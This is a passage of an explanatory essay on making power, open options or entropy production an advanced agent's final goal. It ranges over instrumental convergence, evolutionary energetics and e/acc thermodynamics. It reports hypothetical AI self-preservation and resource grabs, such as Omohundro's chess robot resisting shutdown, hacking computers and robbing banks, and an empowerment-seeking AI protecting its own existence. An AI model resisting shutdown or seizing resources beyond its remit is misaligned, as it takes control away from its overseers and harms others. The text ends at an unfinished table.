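# Power and open options as final goals for advanced agents

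## What does it mean to give an agent power as its final goal?

In the theory of artificial agents, a *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and *power* is an agent's ability to bring about whichever of many different outcomes it might want. Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI treats power as a means to an agent's other goals. Some writers propose instead that an advanced agent should aim at power itself, or at keeping options open, with no fixed goal beyond that.

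Three imaginary agents show how power differs from other final goals. The best known is the paperclip maximiser. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), describes a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would convert first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. An entropy maximiser would aim at a physical process instead, using up usable energy as fast as it could and leaving waste heat behind. Each of these goals implies a finished world, either full of paperclips or uniformly lukewarm. The third agent wants only to be able to do things. It might well build a paperclip factory to gain the ability to make paperclips, but it wouldn't value the paperclips themselves.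 It would see a finished world, with nothing left to decide, as a failure.

### Means and ends

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. English blurs the distinction, as the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out: people "want" to save a sister's life and "want" to give her penicillin, with the same verb for both. The essay separates them with a small decision model. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function P, which holds the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

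EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 after penicillin and 0.3 without it, those are also the expected utilities of the two actions, and the agent gives the penicillin. Penicillin does not appear in U, so its value comes entirely from P and would disappear if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia.

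This gives "power as a final goal" a fairly exact meaning. For the paperclip maximiser, power matters through P, because a powerful agent is more likely to end up with many paperclips. Making power a final goal means writing it into U. The two agents can look alike for a long time, as both gather energy and machinery, but they spend these resources differently. The paperclip maximiser will use up its last reserves to make one more paperclip if no better use for them remains, while the agent with power in its utility function spends only when it expects that doing so will let it do more afterwards.

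An agent can also come to value a means as an end without anyone intending it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

### The two theses about goals

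The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument that advanced agents would seek resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro's standing example is a chess robot, which has a reason to resist being switched off because it would then win no games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) argued that the robot also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since more computing power would improve its play and money would buy chess books and tutors. He called such aims "instrumental subgoals". In the 2008 talk that presented the original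 paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he said he did not care what the goal was, because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals.

Bostrom (2012) presents two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis can hold even if some goals are irrational or immoral in a richer sense. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis leaves open how hard it would be to give an agent a particular goal.

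The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

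Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he observed, though filing one serves many human ends. He and Omohundro thought of resources in the same way, as things an agent acquires for the sake of other goals. Bostrom says explicitly that an agent may forgo more intelligence, technology or matter when acquiring it would hinder its goals more than help them. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the word "power" rarely appears in either argument. Later writers grouped survival, information and resources under that word because each adds to what an agent can do.

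Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could have power as its final goal, just as it could have paperclips. Under the convergence thesis, power is useful for almost any final goal, which explains why someone might think of making it one. Neither thesis implies that power should be a final goal, and there is a separate dispute about whether being useful for almost any goal is a reason to make something a goal in itself.

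Thorstad also distinguishes two claims within the convergence thesis, that certain means would help with many goals and that agents will pursue those means. The first does not imply the second. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney replies that the thesis contains at least an element of truth. His theorem, one of several on power-seeking, is meant to establish this for agents with randomly generated goals. He grants that the thesis may predict little when the available choices cannot be ranked by power.

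Thorstad's point is a good objection to predictions about agents in general, but it is no reason to worry less about an agent whose *only* final goal is power. Such an agent has no scruples that could conflict with pursuing power, so a designer who gave it that goal would close the gap that Thorstad found in the argument.

### Resources, options and power

In everyday speech, "power" has a second sense, the ability to get what one desires. Thomas Hobbes came close to this sense in *Leviathan* (in the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*), where he defined a man's power as "his present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Tarsney sets the desire-based sense aside because he wants to predict behaviour without knowing an agent's goals. He defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider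 range of probability distributions over outcomes. A further reason to use his definition here is that the desire-based one becomes circular if power is all the agent desires, since power would then be the ability to get power.

*Resources* are stocks, such as energy, matter, money, computing capacity and knowledge, that give an agent power under the right conditions. A trunk full of banknotes is a large resource, but it gives no power if nobody will accept them. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2018) stresses that money can influence people only if there is a stable financial system, which depends on a vast number of people acting in concert. The political theorist Peter Morriss called the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". *Power, Capability and Ableness* (Dowding, 2008) answers that the reduction is harmless if one measures resources relative to other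 people's, since the power of money depends on how it is distributed. The power a resource gives also depends on who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can use their means to do things. If the currency collapsed, an agent that valued power would stop hoarding banknotes, but one that valued the banknotes themselves would continue.

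*Options* are the outcomes an agent could still reach from where it is. Counting them can be misleading, since a menu that lists the same soup under forty names offers little choice. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues found that a large majority of participants ranked sets of options by size when judging freedom, though the same people used varied rules when judging welfare. Economists usually rank a set by its best member instead, so an extra dish adds value only if the diner would order it. On that view, the value of options is purely instrumental. An agent that wanted open options for their own sake would give up other things to keep dishes on the menu that it will never order, and its designer would have to decide when two dishes count as different.

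Now suppose the forty dishes really differ, but the kitchen ignores the order and sends out one at random. Forty outcomes are possible, but the diner has no power over which one occurs because the order has no effect.

### Two entropies, and a physicist's "power"

The random kitchen is a case of high *Shannon entropy*, a measure in bits of how uncertain or varied an outcome is. If each outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the Shannon entropy is

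H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has zero. In physics, *thermodynamic entropy* roughly measures how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do useful work. *Entropy production* is the rate at which a physical process turns usable energy into waste heat and disorder.

Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy are mathematically related. Shannon's formula, applied to the possible microscopic arrangements of a body in equilibrium, gives its thermodynamic entropy up to a constant factor. The two quantities differ when the question is about anything other than molecules. Burning a log produces a lot of thermodynamic entropy, even though the resulting heap of ash is entirely predictable. A coin toss resolves a full bit of uncertainty but produces very little heat.

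Neither quantity measures power, and higher Shannon entropy can even mean less of it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses *empowerment*, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. Empowerment falls when a given action can lead to a wider spread of states, because the agent has less control over what happens.

In physics, "power" means the rate at which a system transfers or uses energy. *Energy flux* is a less confusing name for the rate at which a system takes in and uses energy. A bonfire has a high energy flux but no power in the agent's sense, because it makes no choices. An idle agent with a full battery may have a good deal of power despite its low energy flux. Bertrand Russell, whom Menge quotes, thought power was fundamental to social science in the sense that energy is fundamental to physics, but he was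 comparing the roles of the two concepts. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) calls energy a powerful enabler for nearly any nontrivial goal. Energy is therefore a resource for an agent, which has as much reason to store it as to use it.

### Two doors

Much of the formal work on power uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward.

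- A *state* is the situation the agent is in at a given moment.
- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads, with some probability, to the next state.
- A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state.
- A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at a step, and higher numbers are better.
- *Discounting* shrinks later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that the agent maximises *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on.

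A low γ gives the agent a short *horizon*, which is how far ahead it looks.

In a toy world that illustrates these terms, an agent stands before two doors. One leads to a closed room, an end state that the agent can never leave. The other leads to a hall with four more doors, each leading to a different end state. Going through a door takes one step, and the agent cannot go back through it. The hall therefore gives access to more end states, but the closed room is not one of them.

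An agent with an ordinary final goal chooses according to which end state it wants. If that end state is the closed room, the hall's four doors have no value to it. An agent whose final goal is to have open options will favour the hall, provided the four end states its doors lead to differ in some way that matters.

### Whose power, and in what role?

Three proposals share this vocabulary, and they would produce quite different machines.

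In the first case, the agent maximises its own power. *Agent-centric learning* takes this approach, treating empowerment as a general-purpose objective on the grounds that being able to bring about diverse futures is useful whatever the final goal turns out to be. Such an agent goes to the hall whether or not anyone has a use for what lies beyond it.

A designer can instead give the agent an ordinary task and discourage it from destroying options, usually with an *impact penalty*, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes what can still be achieved afterwards. Suppose the agent has to deliver a parcel, which can go equally well to the closed room or to an end state beyond the hall. A penalty on lost options could lead the agent to choose the hall, where more options stay open for longer. With no parcel to deliver, this agent would have no reason to go through either door, while a power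 maximiser would still have a reason to do so.

The remaining proposal is to make human power the agent's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores an AI system that uses measures of human power to increase that power sustainably and to manage its distribution fairly across individuals and over time. In the toy world, a person stands before the two doors, and the machine tries to keep the hall within that person's reach. The machine's own power is again a means to its goal. According to the paper, such a system can be expected to protect its own existence and functionality. The paper leaves open whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power grows along with its own.

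## Have evolution and technology selected for power?

Power appeals as a final goal partly because of natural history. Living things, and later their machines, have captured more and more energy over time, and several scientists have argued that competition caused this. If they are right, gathering the means to act has at least been a successful strategy for a very long time. But most of their evidence concerns energy flux, so the argument also depends on how closely energy flux tracks an agent's power to act.

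### Lotka's argument

The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka published the classic version of this argument in 1922, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*. He starts from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that organisms compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can still do work. Organisms that are better at capturing this energy, and at using it in ways that preserve their species, will come to outnumber the rest. If living things already use all the energy within reach, selection only changes which organisms get it. But if some is unused, such as sunlight falling on bare rock, an organism that can live there adds to the total energy used instead of taking energy from its neighbours. Selection preserves such organisms whenever they arise, so the total flow of energy through the living world increases.

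The same reasoning applies to matter. Where there is spare matter as well as spare energy, the mass of living things can grow, and the energy flux grows with it. Where matter runs short, life can still use more energy by cycling the same matter faster. Lotka's example is the American harvest, then about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories a year, enough to feed about 105 million people. If farmers doubled their crops' growth rate and harvested twice a year, the land would feed twice as many people, though the fields would hold no more crop at any one time.

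Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the energy flux "so far as compatible with the constraints" on the system. He cautioned that the flux rises only if variation supplies suitable organisms, though he thought this probable given the enormous variety of life. In an addendum, he wrote that where energy is scarce, the most economical organism has the advantage. He also admitted that the meaning of the phrase about constraints remained to be established. This is a large concession, because unless someone specifies the constraints in advance, a slow desert shrub and a fast-growing weed can both count as confirmation.

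A century later, Bettencourt's *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* argues that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does imply that every organism needs available energy, but not that an organism with more energy will use it to produce descendants. A mule, for example, can pull a plough all its life and leave no descendants.

### Speed, efficiency and waste heat

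In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton added that there is a trade-off between speed and efficiency. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, retell the pair's main example, a rope over a pulley with a basket at each end. Rocks in the descending basket lift coal in the other. With very little coal, the basket rises quickly but delivers little, and most of the energy turns into heat when the rocks hit the ground. With nearly as much coal as rock, hardly any energy is wasted, but the basket rises slowly. A load somewhere between the two delivers coal at the highest rate.

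A simple model puts it halfway. Let the coal weigh a fraction *x* of the rocks, so that *x* is also the efficiency, the share of the input energy that does useful work. If speed is proportional to the difference in weight, 1 − *x*, then the useful work done per second is proportional to

*x*(1 − *x*),

which peaks at *x* = ½. Odum and Pinkerton concluded that a system does useful work fastest at about 50% of its ideal efficiency. The exact figure depends on how speed responds to the load. If a frictionless pulley starts each trip from rest, its average speed varies with √((1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*)) instead, and the best load comes out at about 62%.

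Odum's general claim was that the systems that prevail work at the peak of this curve. He later called this the *maximum power principle*, using "power" in the physicist's sense. Unlike Lotka, he counted only useful energy, the part that can contribute to survival and reproduction.

Other writers then restated the claim in terms of entropy. Most of the energy that organisms take in eventually leaves as waste heat, so a larger energy flux normally produces more entropy. Hall and McWhirter describe how Lotka's idea led, through Odum, to a *maximum entropy production principle*, which holds that natural systems develop so as to produce entropy as fast as they can. They object that selection acts on the useful energy an organism absorbs, and that entropy production rises only as a side effect. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, finds that Lotka's principle becomes a principle about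 entropy only under stringent extra conditions. A forest fire, for example, can release in an afternoon energy that the trees stored over decades. It produces entropy very quickly but leaves less living matter to capture sunlight. Lotka's principle therefore gives little support to proposals to make entropy production a goal.

The evidence for the maximum power principle is thin. According to Hall and McWhirter, Odum never really tested it and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible. Some of his successors tried. In the Luquillo forest of Puerto Rico, Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration at different heights up a mountain. They found the greatest net photosynthesis partway up, at around 800 metres, as they had predicted. That is good evidence of a trade-off, but a forest could have a best altitude for gaining energy whether or not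 competition had pushed it towards greater energy use. Odum also applied the principle to hurricanes and stars, but Lotka's argument cannot explain them because they leave no offspring to compete.

### Vermeij's case from the fossil record

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij makes the most detailed historical case. His *Power, competition, and the nature of history* (2019) defines power as energy taken up and spent per unit time. This is energy flux again, but Vermeij connects it to ability, because organisms that spend more energy gain more control over themselves and their surroundings. For instance, they can move faster, keep their bodies warm, and leave a bad place for a better one.

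He argues that competition for locally scarce resources is universal, and that the winners tend to be those that gain or use more energy. Losers often survive where there is less energy to be had, and some of their descendants become more powerful as they adapt to powerful enemies. Winners also make their ecosystems more productive, for example when burrowing animals stir oxygen into the seabed, and the richer ecosystem can then support still hungrier competitors. His measures include these:

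| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the largest organism | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ mm³, 3.4 billion years ago | 10¹² mm³, reached in the last 540 million years |
| Productivity of the oceans | About 6% of today's, 1.4 billion years ago | Today's level |
| Highest rate of photosynthesis in land plants | Level before flowering plants | At least four times higher, from about 100 million years ago |
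| Thickest beds of fossil shells | About 65 cm in the Ordovician and Silurian | 2 m in the Jurassic, 6 m today |

Over the history of life, maximum body size rose by a factor of 10¹⁸ and energy use per individual by a factor of about 10¹⁴. Most of the growth came in two jumps, with the first cells that had nuclei and then with the first animals. Mass extinctions reversed the trend only briefly. The extinction that ended the Cretaceous cut the mass of the largest land animals from about 15,000 kg to 100 kg, but Vermeij estimates that all such reversals and recoveries together took up less than 4% of the last 540 million years.

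These figures are mostly for the largest, fastest or thickest examples, as Vermeij acknowledges. He adds that probably a large majority of lineages declined after a peak. Another possible explanation, which he attributes to the biologists Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon among others, is that the extremes grew through random change. Life began small and slow, with almost no room to become smaller or slower. Similarly, if a crowd starts against a wall and wanders at random, the person farthest from the wall will get farther and farther away, though nobody prefers that direction.

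Vermeij replies that competition is everywhere in the living world, so the random model applies to almost no cases. That isn't quite enough, because competition could be everywhere and still favour low energy use as often as high. His better evidence is that 23 major innovations of the last 400 million years, all of which raised energy use, each evolved independently in more than one lineage. This repetition suggests that high energy use is an advantage in many settings, though not necessarily in most.

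### Tapeworms, microbes and the quarrel over fitness

Tapeworms have lost the gut their ancestors had. They live in digested food and can absorb what they need through their skin. The bacterium that causes leprosy has lost the use of a large share of its genes. Such parasites have lost abilities and flourished. They could be counted among Vermeij's losers in their refuges, but only awkwardly, because they live inside the winners.

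Microbes are an even bigger exception. They were the only life on Earth for most of its history, and they still far outweigh all animals combined. *All sizes fit the Red Queen* gives a reason large species do not take over. Large species use energy more efficiently and can maintain more living mass on the same energy supply, but small ones have shorter generations and expand faster when they get the chance.

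Brown et al. (2024), in *Life, Death and Energy*, argue that a faster metabolism gives no inherent fitness advantage. In a stable population, parents of any species just replace themselves, leaving about one gram of surviving offspring, or 22.4 kilojoules, per gram of parent. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, reply that this holds only where the energy supply stays constant, and that the supply available to life has grown over time. Burger and colleagues then objected that if selection favoured power, "species with low-powered life histories would be long extinct". In *Reply to Burger et al* (2026), Vermeij and colleagues point out that even the most powerful species cannot eliminate the weak ones. This seems right, and it answers the objection as stated. But they also count body mass, number of offspring, muscular force and speed among the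 many dimensions of power, which makes it hard to think of an adaptation that would be evidence against their view.

Rejecting equal fitness doesn't by itself show that evolution selects for power either. Glazier (2026) rejects it in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, partly because it ignores the timing of reproduction. A deer and a deer mouse may leave similar numbers of offspring over a lifetime, but the mouse matures sooner, so its population can grow much faster. Glazier cites a comparison of 42 species, from viruses to mammals, in which maximum population growth rate scales with body mass to the −0.26 power. Smaller species therefore tend to be fitter by this measure, and a species ten times heavier than another would have a maximum population growth rate about 45% lower.

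High energy use can also endanger a species. *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits* found that, among western Atlantic molluscs, each extra milliwatt of basal metabolism was associated with roughly 11% lower odds of survival. Vermeij accepts that short-term competitive advantages often conflict with a lineage's long-term survival.

Natural selection ultimately favors genes that leave more copies of themselves. Using more energy often helps an organism make those copies, and then energy use rises. But if worms make more copies without a gut, they evolve to lose it. Energy flux can also rise without any gain in copies. Peacock (2011) observes that an organism might increase its ecosystem's capacity to circulate energy while its own gene frequency does not change.

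Selection for some result also doesn't produce animals that want that result. A fox wants the rabbit and has no desires about energy flux or gene frequencies, even though both helped shape its appetite. So the fossil record could show a continual rise in energy use even if no creature in it had power as a final goal.

### Engines and civilisations

The rise in energy use is much easier to see among humans. In the 1940s, the anthropologist Leslie White used it to measure cultural development. He argued that culture advances as people harness more energy per person per year, or as their tools use that energy more efficiently. A resting human body uses about 100 watts. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or about 2,400 watts per person, which is about 24 times what a resting body uses.

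Hall and McWhirter reproduce a list of machines that supports the same point. A man pushing a lever delivers 0.05 horsepower, a Roman water mill 3, and a steam engine of 1800 about 40. By 1900 a ship's engine delivered 8,000, and a nuclear plant of 1970 delivered 1.5 million. Use of coal, oil and gas has grown nearly 800-fold since 1750. The machine list has the same weakness as the list of largest organisms, because it includes only the most powerful machines of their time and omits low-power ones such as pocket calculators.

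The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev extended the idea to civilisations elsewhere in 1964. His Type I used about as much energy as humanity did at the time, Type II used the output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later raised the threshold for Type I to 10¹⁶ watts and allowed for fractions with the formula

*K* = (log₁₀ *F* − 6) / 10,

where *F* is a civilisation's energy flux in watts. For humanity *K* is about 0.73. Each whole step up the scale multiplies the energy flux by ten billion.

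These are poor measures of power in the agent's sense. A household that replaces a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt one of equal brightness has lost no ability and has energy to spare. White's account can register the improvement because he included efficiency, but the change is a tiny step backwards on Kardashev's scale. Measuring energy use per gram doesn't help much. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* describes a measure of this kind, Eric Chaisson's "energy rate density". A brain uses some 14 watts per kilogram and a car engine at full throttle several hundred, so the engine ranks above the brain.

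Competition plausibly drove the rise in the case of farming. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers and so supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet the early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Competition favored societies that got more food from their land, regardless of how their people fared, and hardly anyone could choose otherwise. Similarly, Odum thought that while fossil fuels remained plentiful, a society that held back from using them would be overtaken by those that didn't.

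### If competition goes unchecked

Bostrom applied this worry to the future in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined minds that run as software and can copy themselves at will in an unregulated economy. Human play, humour and art may have evolved partly as signals of quality that were hard to fake. If artificial minds could prove their quality with less effort, those that kept up such pastimes would waste resources, and minds that only worked would gradually outcompete them. In a darker scenario, even consciousness disappears because its benefits no longer justify the resources it uses. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might require a *singleton*, a single top-level decision-making order that could set rules for everyone.

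Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In one of his examples, agents spread through space, and those that use resources for anything besides reproducing and claiming more space might lose out, until the remaining agents have no other goals. A world government could prevent this, as could strong coordination among many actors, or weapons and defences that made territory easy to hold. People today keep many practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi suspects they can do this only while wealth is far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for selection to catch up, and neither condition need last. But he thinks AI systems with stable goals might preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely.

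The prospect of AI that evolves has become less remote. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves evolve. The paper suggests that they might bring about a major transition in evolution. Only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years.

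Bostrom's own convergence thesis gives a reason to doubt that such competition must wipe out other goals. A patient agent that loves music has the same reason to gather resources as an agent that wants only resources, because it can expand now and listen later. It falls behind if it regularly spends resources on music along the way. If that spending lets a rival's numbers grow faster by just a tenth of a percentage point a year, then after 10,000 years the rival will have gained on the music lover by a factor of about 22,000. The music lover can avoid this loss by postponing all the music until the expansion is over. Much therefore depends on whether the competition ever ends, and in particular on whether agents can eventually hold what they have without continuing to expand.

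Even if the competition never ended, the winners wouldn't be agents with power as their final goal. Assadi's colonisers care primarily about reproducing themselves, so they are closer to a paperclip maximiser that makes copies of itself instead of paperclips. An agent that valued open options for their own sake would spend resources maintaining abilities it had no present use for. Under relentless competition, selection would eliminate such an agent, just as it eliminated the tapeworm's unused gut.

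### What spreads and what is good

A long trend towards greater energy use is evidence about what is useful as a means. If warm blood, steam engines and larger harvests have repeatedly helped very different competitors to prevail, this gives some empirical support to the thesis that resources serve many ends. It is also a practical warning to anyone designing an agent with a goal other than power, since an agent that cannot compete with rivals that seek more resources may not survive to pursue its goal.

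None of this makes power worth wanting for its own sake. Smallpox spread for centuries, but that did not make it good. Hall and McWhirter write that the wars and exploitation of the human past also "appear to have been selected for". Concluding from the trend that power should be a final goal requires a further premise, either that what prevails is good or that means which always help deserve to become ends. The philosopher Nick Land, who draws on evolution, defends a conclusion of the second kind, but that conclusion needs its own argument.

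Even people who accept growth as their standard can disagree about what it requires. Hall and McWhirter compare Odum with Friedrich Nietzsche, who held that a "will to power" guides living things and judged moralities by whether they helped life to grow. Nietzsche thought that democracy, religion and peace all stunted growth, whereas Odum thought that democracy and some forms of religion promoted it, and that war, though useful at certain stages, eventually undermined a mature society.

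## Why prefer power to entropy as a goal?

If life and technology have tended to use more energy, they have also tended to produce more entropy, as waste heat. Several writers think the tendency to produce entropy is more fundamental. On their view, survival, reproduction and even intelligence are ways of depleting usable energy. If they are right, an agent built to produce entropy would at least be aiming at something life has always done.

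### Tyler's answer to Dawkins

In *River Out of Eden* (1995), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined that a divine engineer had designed living creatures, and asked what the engineer was trying to maximise. He called this quantity "God's utility function" and concluded that it was DNA survival. Tim Tyler's essay *God's Utility Function* proposes entropy production instead. Organisms seek out sources of order such as food and sunlight, extract work from them and excrete degraded waste. Trees grow tall to reach the light first. Tyler sees the experimental fusion reactor that humans are building in France as a step towards using up energy even faster.

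Tyler mainly argues that entropy production explains roughly the same things as DNA survival and much more. A flame has no DNA, but it starts other flames and uses up fuel. He therefore treats genes as part of the mechanism by which organisms keep producing entropy. The essay describes nature and does not tell anyone to produce entropy.

The wider scope would be an advantage if the theory predicted as much about organisms as Dawkins's does. DNA survival explains why a worker bee dies defending sisters who share many of her genes, but her death makes no obvious difference to entropy. Grazing animals are a harder case. As one participant in an online forum pointed out to Tyler, they keep much of the world's grassland and fertile ocean cropped, which reduces photosynthesis and so, in the short term, entropy production. Tyler replied that herbivores had extended life underground and had eventually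 led to oil drilling, international flights and nuclear power. But if the theory can explain grazing by effects that came hundreds of millions of years later, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

Tyler also appeals to the expected utility theorem to argue that a system which seems to maximise two quantities is really maximising a single quantity. The theorem shows that agents whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways choose as if they were maximising one utility function. A forest doesn't choose between gambles, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has a utility function.

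### Purpose in the sense that a tornado has one

Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan develop a similar idea in *Into the Cool* (2005). They write that "nature abhors a gradient", which is a difference in temperature, pressure or chemical concentration across a distance, and that complex structures arise that help to level gradients out. A tornado evens out a difference in air pressure and then disappears. Life helps to even out the temperature difference between the hot Sun and cold space over billions of years, and Schneider and Sagan call this life's natural purpose.

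Project Syndicate's *Science and the Meaning of Life* argues that organised matter spreads energy faster than disorganised matter. Its example is an upturned bottle of beer, which empties faster and more smoothly if the drinker spins it first, because an eddy forms. The argument is meant to answer the objection that, on Schneider and Sagan's view, evolution should end in a nuclear explosion that pulverises the Earth. It is a weak answer, since a nuclear explosion also spreads energy very fast. Sagan (2013) has a better one, that we exist to spread energy "more rapidly, more long lastingly" than would happen without us. He observes that even a sleeping person produces more entropy than a corpse. However, a cremation produces entropy faster than the sleeper while it lasts, so speed and duration can conflict, and his formula doesn't settle how to weigh them.

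Schneider and Sagan use "purpose" as a biologist does when saying that smelling is the purpose of a nose. A purpose in this sense is an effect that helps explain why a thing exists, and it gives nobody a reason to want more of that effect. Schneider and Sagan are describing nature, though readers can easily mistake the description for a recommendation.

Even the description is doubtful. The physicist Christopher Jarzynski (2006), in a review also titled *Into the Cool*, accepted that organisms must degrade energy to stay alive, but he was not convinced that a requirement to do so with maximum efficiency drives the growth of complexity. He also pointed out that a drop of ink spreads through water but a drop of oil does not, so gradients don't always even out.

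### Dewar and the speed of disorder

The entropy view has a firmer basis in statistics. A hundred coins can all show heads in only one way, but they can show fifty heads in about 10²⁹ ways. If someone keeps turning over coins at random, a tray of heads will drift towards an even mixture because there are so many more even mixtures. Tyler credits Roderick Dewar with using the physicist Edwin Jaynes's work on maximum entropy to extend this reasoning to all irreversible systems. In Tyler's summary, such systems move rapidly towards high-entropy states because those states are more common.

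The coin example shows which way the system will change, but not how fast. The tray reaches the same mixture whether someone turns a coin every second or every year. The second law of thermodynamics requires only that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, whereas Dewar's principle is about how fast entropy rises. Tyler rightly told his critics that the two are different. But deriving Dewar's principle takes further assumptions about what constrains the system, and one critic on the forum objected that Dewar's assumptions were unusual and that he had not justified applying them generally. In any case, the principle describes what matter tends to do, not what anyone should do.

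### Following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology and markets to develop faster. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, two of its founders, who write as Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), base the movement's physics on *dissipative adaptation*, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter can take on forms that absorb and dissipate energy from an outside source. They conclude from this theory that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more *free energy*, or available energy, and converts it to entropy. They present evolution, intelligence and capitalism as products of the same process.

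They then recommend a goal, writing that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe" and to speed the process up. But here they say civilisations should convert free energy "to utility", where before they wrote of converting it to entropy. This is a large change, because a heated house and a burning house both turn free energy into entropy, but only the heated one is useful to the people who live there.

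Their practical advice has yet another basis. They want to preserve variety and the freedom to experiment because a varied population adapts faster, and they oppose central control because it suppresses variety. This is an argument for keeping options open, and its strength doesn't depend on the thermodynamics.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* examines the physics in detail. England builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

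*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = e^Δ*S*

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that a process releases into its surroundings, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1. If Δ*S* is 5, the process is about 148 times as likely as its exact reverse. So a process that dissipates more is harder to undo, but that doesn't make it more likely to happen. England's final equation compares the chances of two possible end states, which depend on average dissipation and three other factors. These are how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could revert from it, and how much dissipation varies between the routes to it. For a whole planet, these are practically impossible to calculate.

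The essay compares a patch of ground that has a tree on it with the same patch without one. Sunlight ends up as heat either way, so the tree makes little difference to the entropy produced. Mercury has no life and is much smaller than the Earth, but it dissipates roughly as much solar energy because it is closer to the Sun. On a rough calculation, the Moon and the living Earth produce about the same entropy from the same amount of sunlight, although Tyler considers the Moon a worse degrader. The Moon absorbs a larger share of the sunlight that reaches it, because the Earth's clouds reflect so much, but the Earth produces more entropy from each joule it absorbs, because it gives off heat at a lower temperature.

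Even with better physics, the argument would not show that people should follow the universe's "will". If that will is a law, people will follow it whatever they choose, just as, in the essay's example, people who fall out of an aeroplane obey gravity. If they can resist it, they still need a reason not to. One reader of the e/acc text imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things.

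### Ten tanks of fuel

Suppose the people in a hut on a desert island have ten tanks of diesel and can't get more. Each tank holds 3 gigajoules (GJ) of energy, and the air is at about 300 kelvin. When heat *Q* flows into surroundings at temperature *T*, their entropy rises by *Q*/*T*, so burning one tank adds 3 GJ / 300 K = 10 megajoules per kelvin. A tank can run the workshop, the water pump or the radio for one day. With *n* tanks left, the people can choose among 3ⁿ schedules of work.

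| Plan | Entropy produced by the end of day 5 | Final entropy produced | Schedules left after day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
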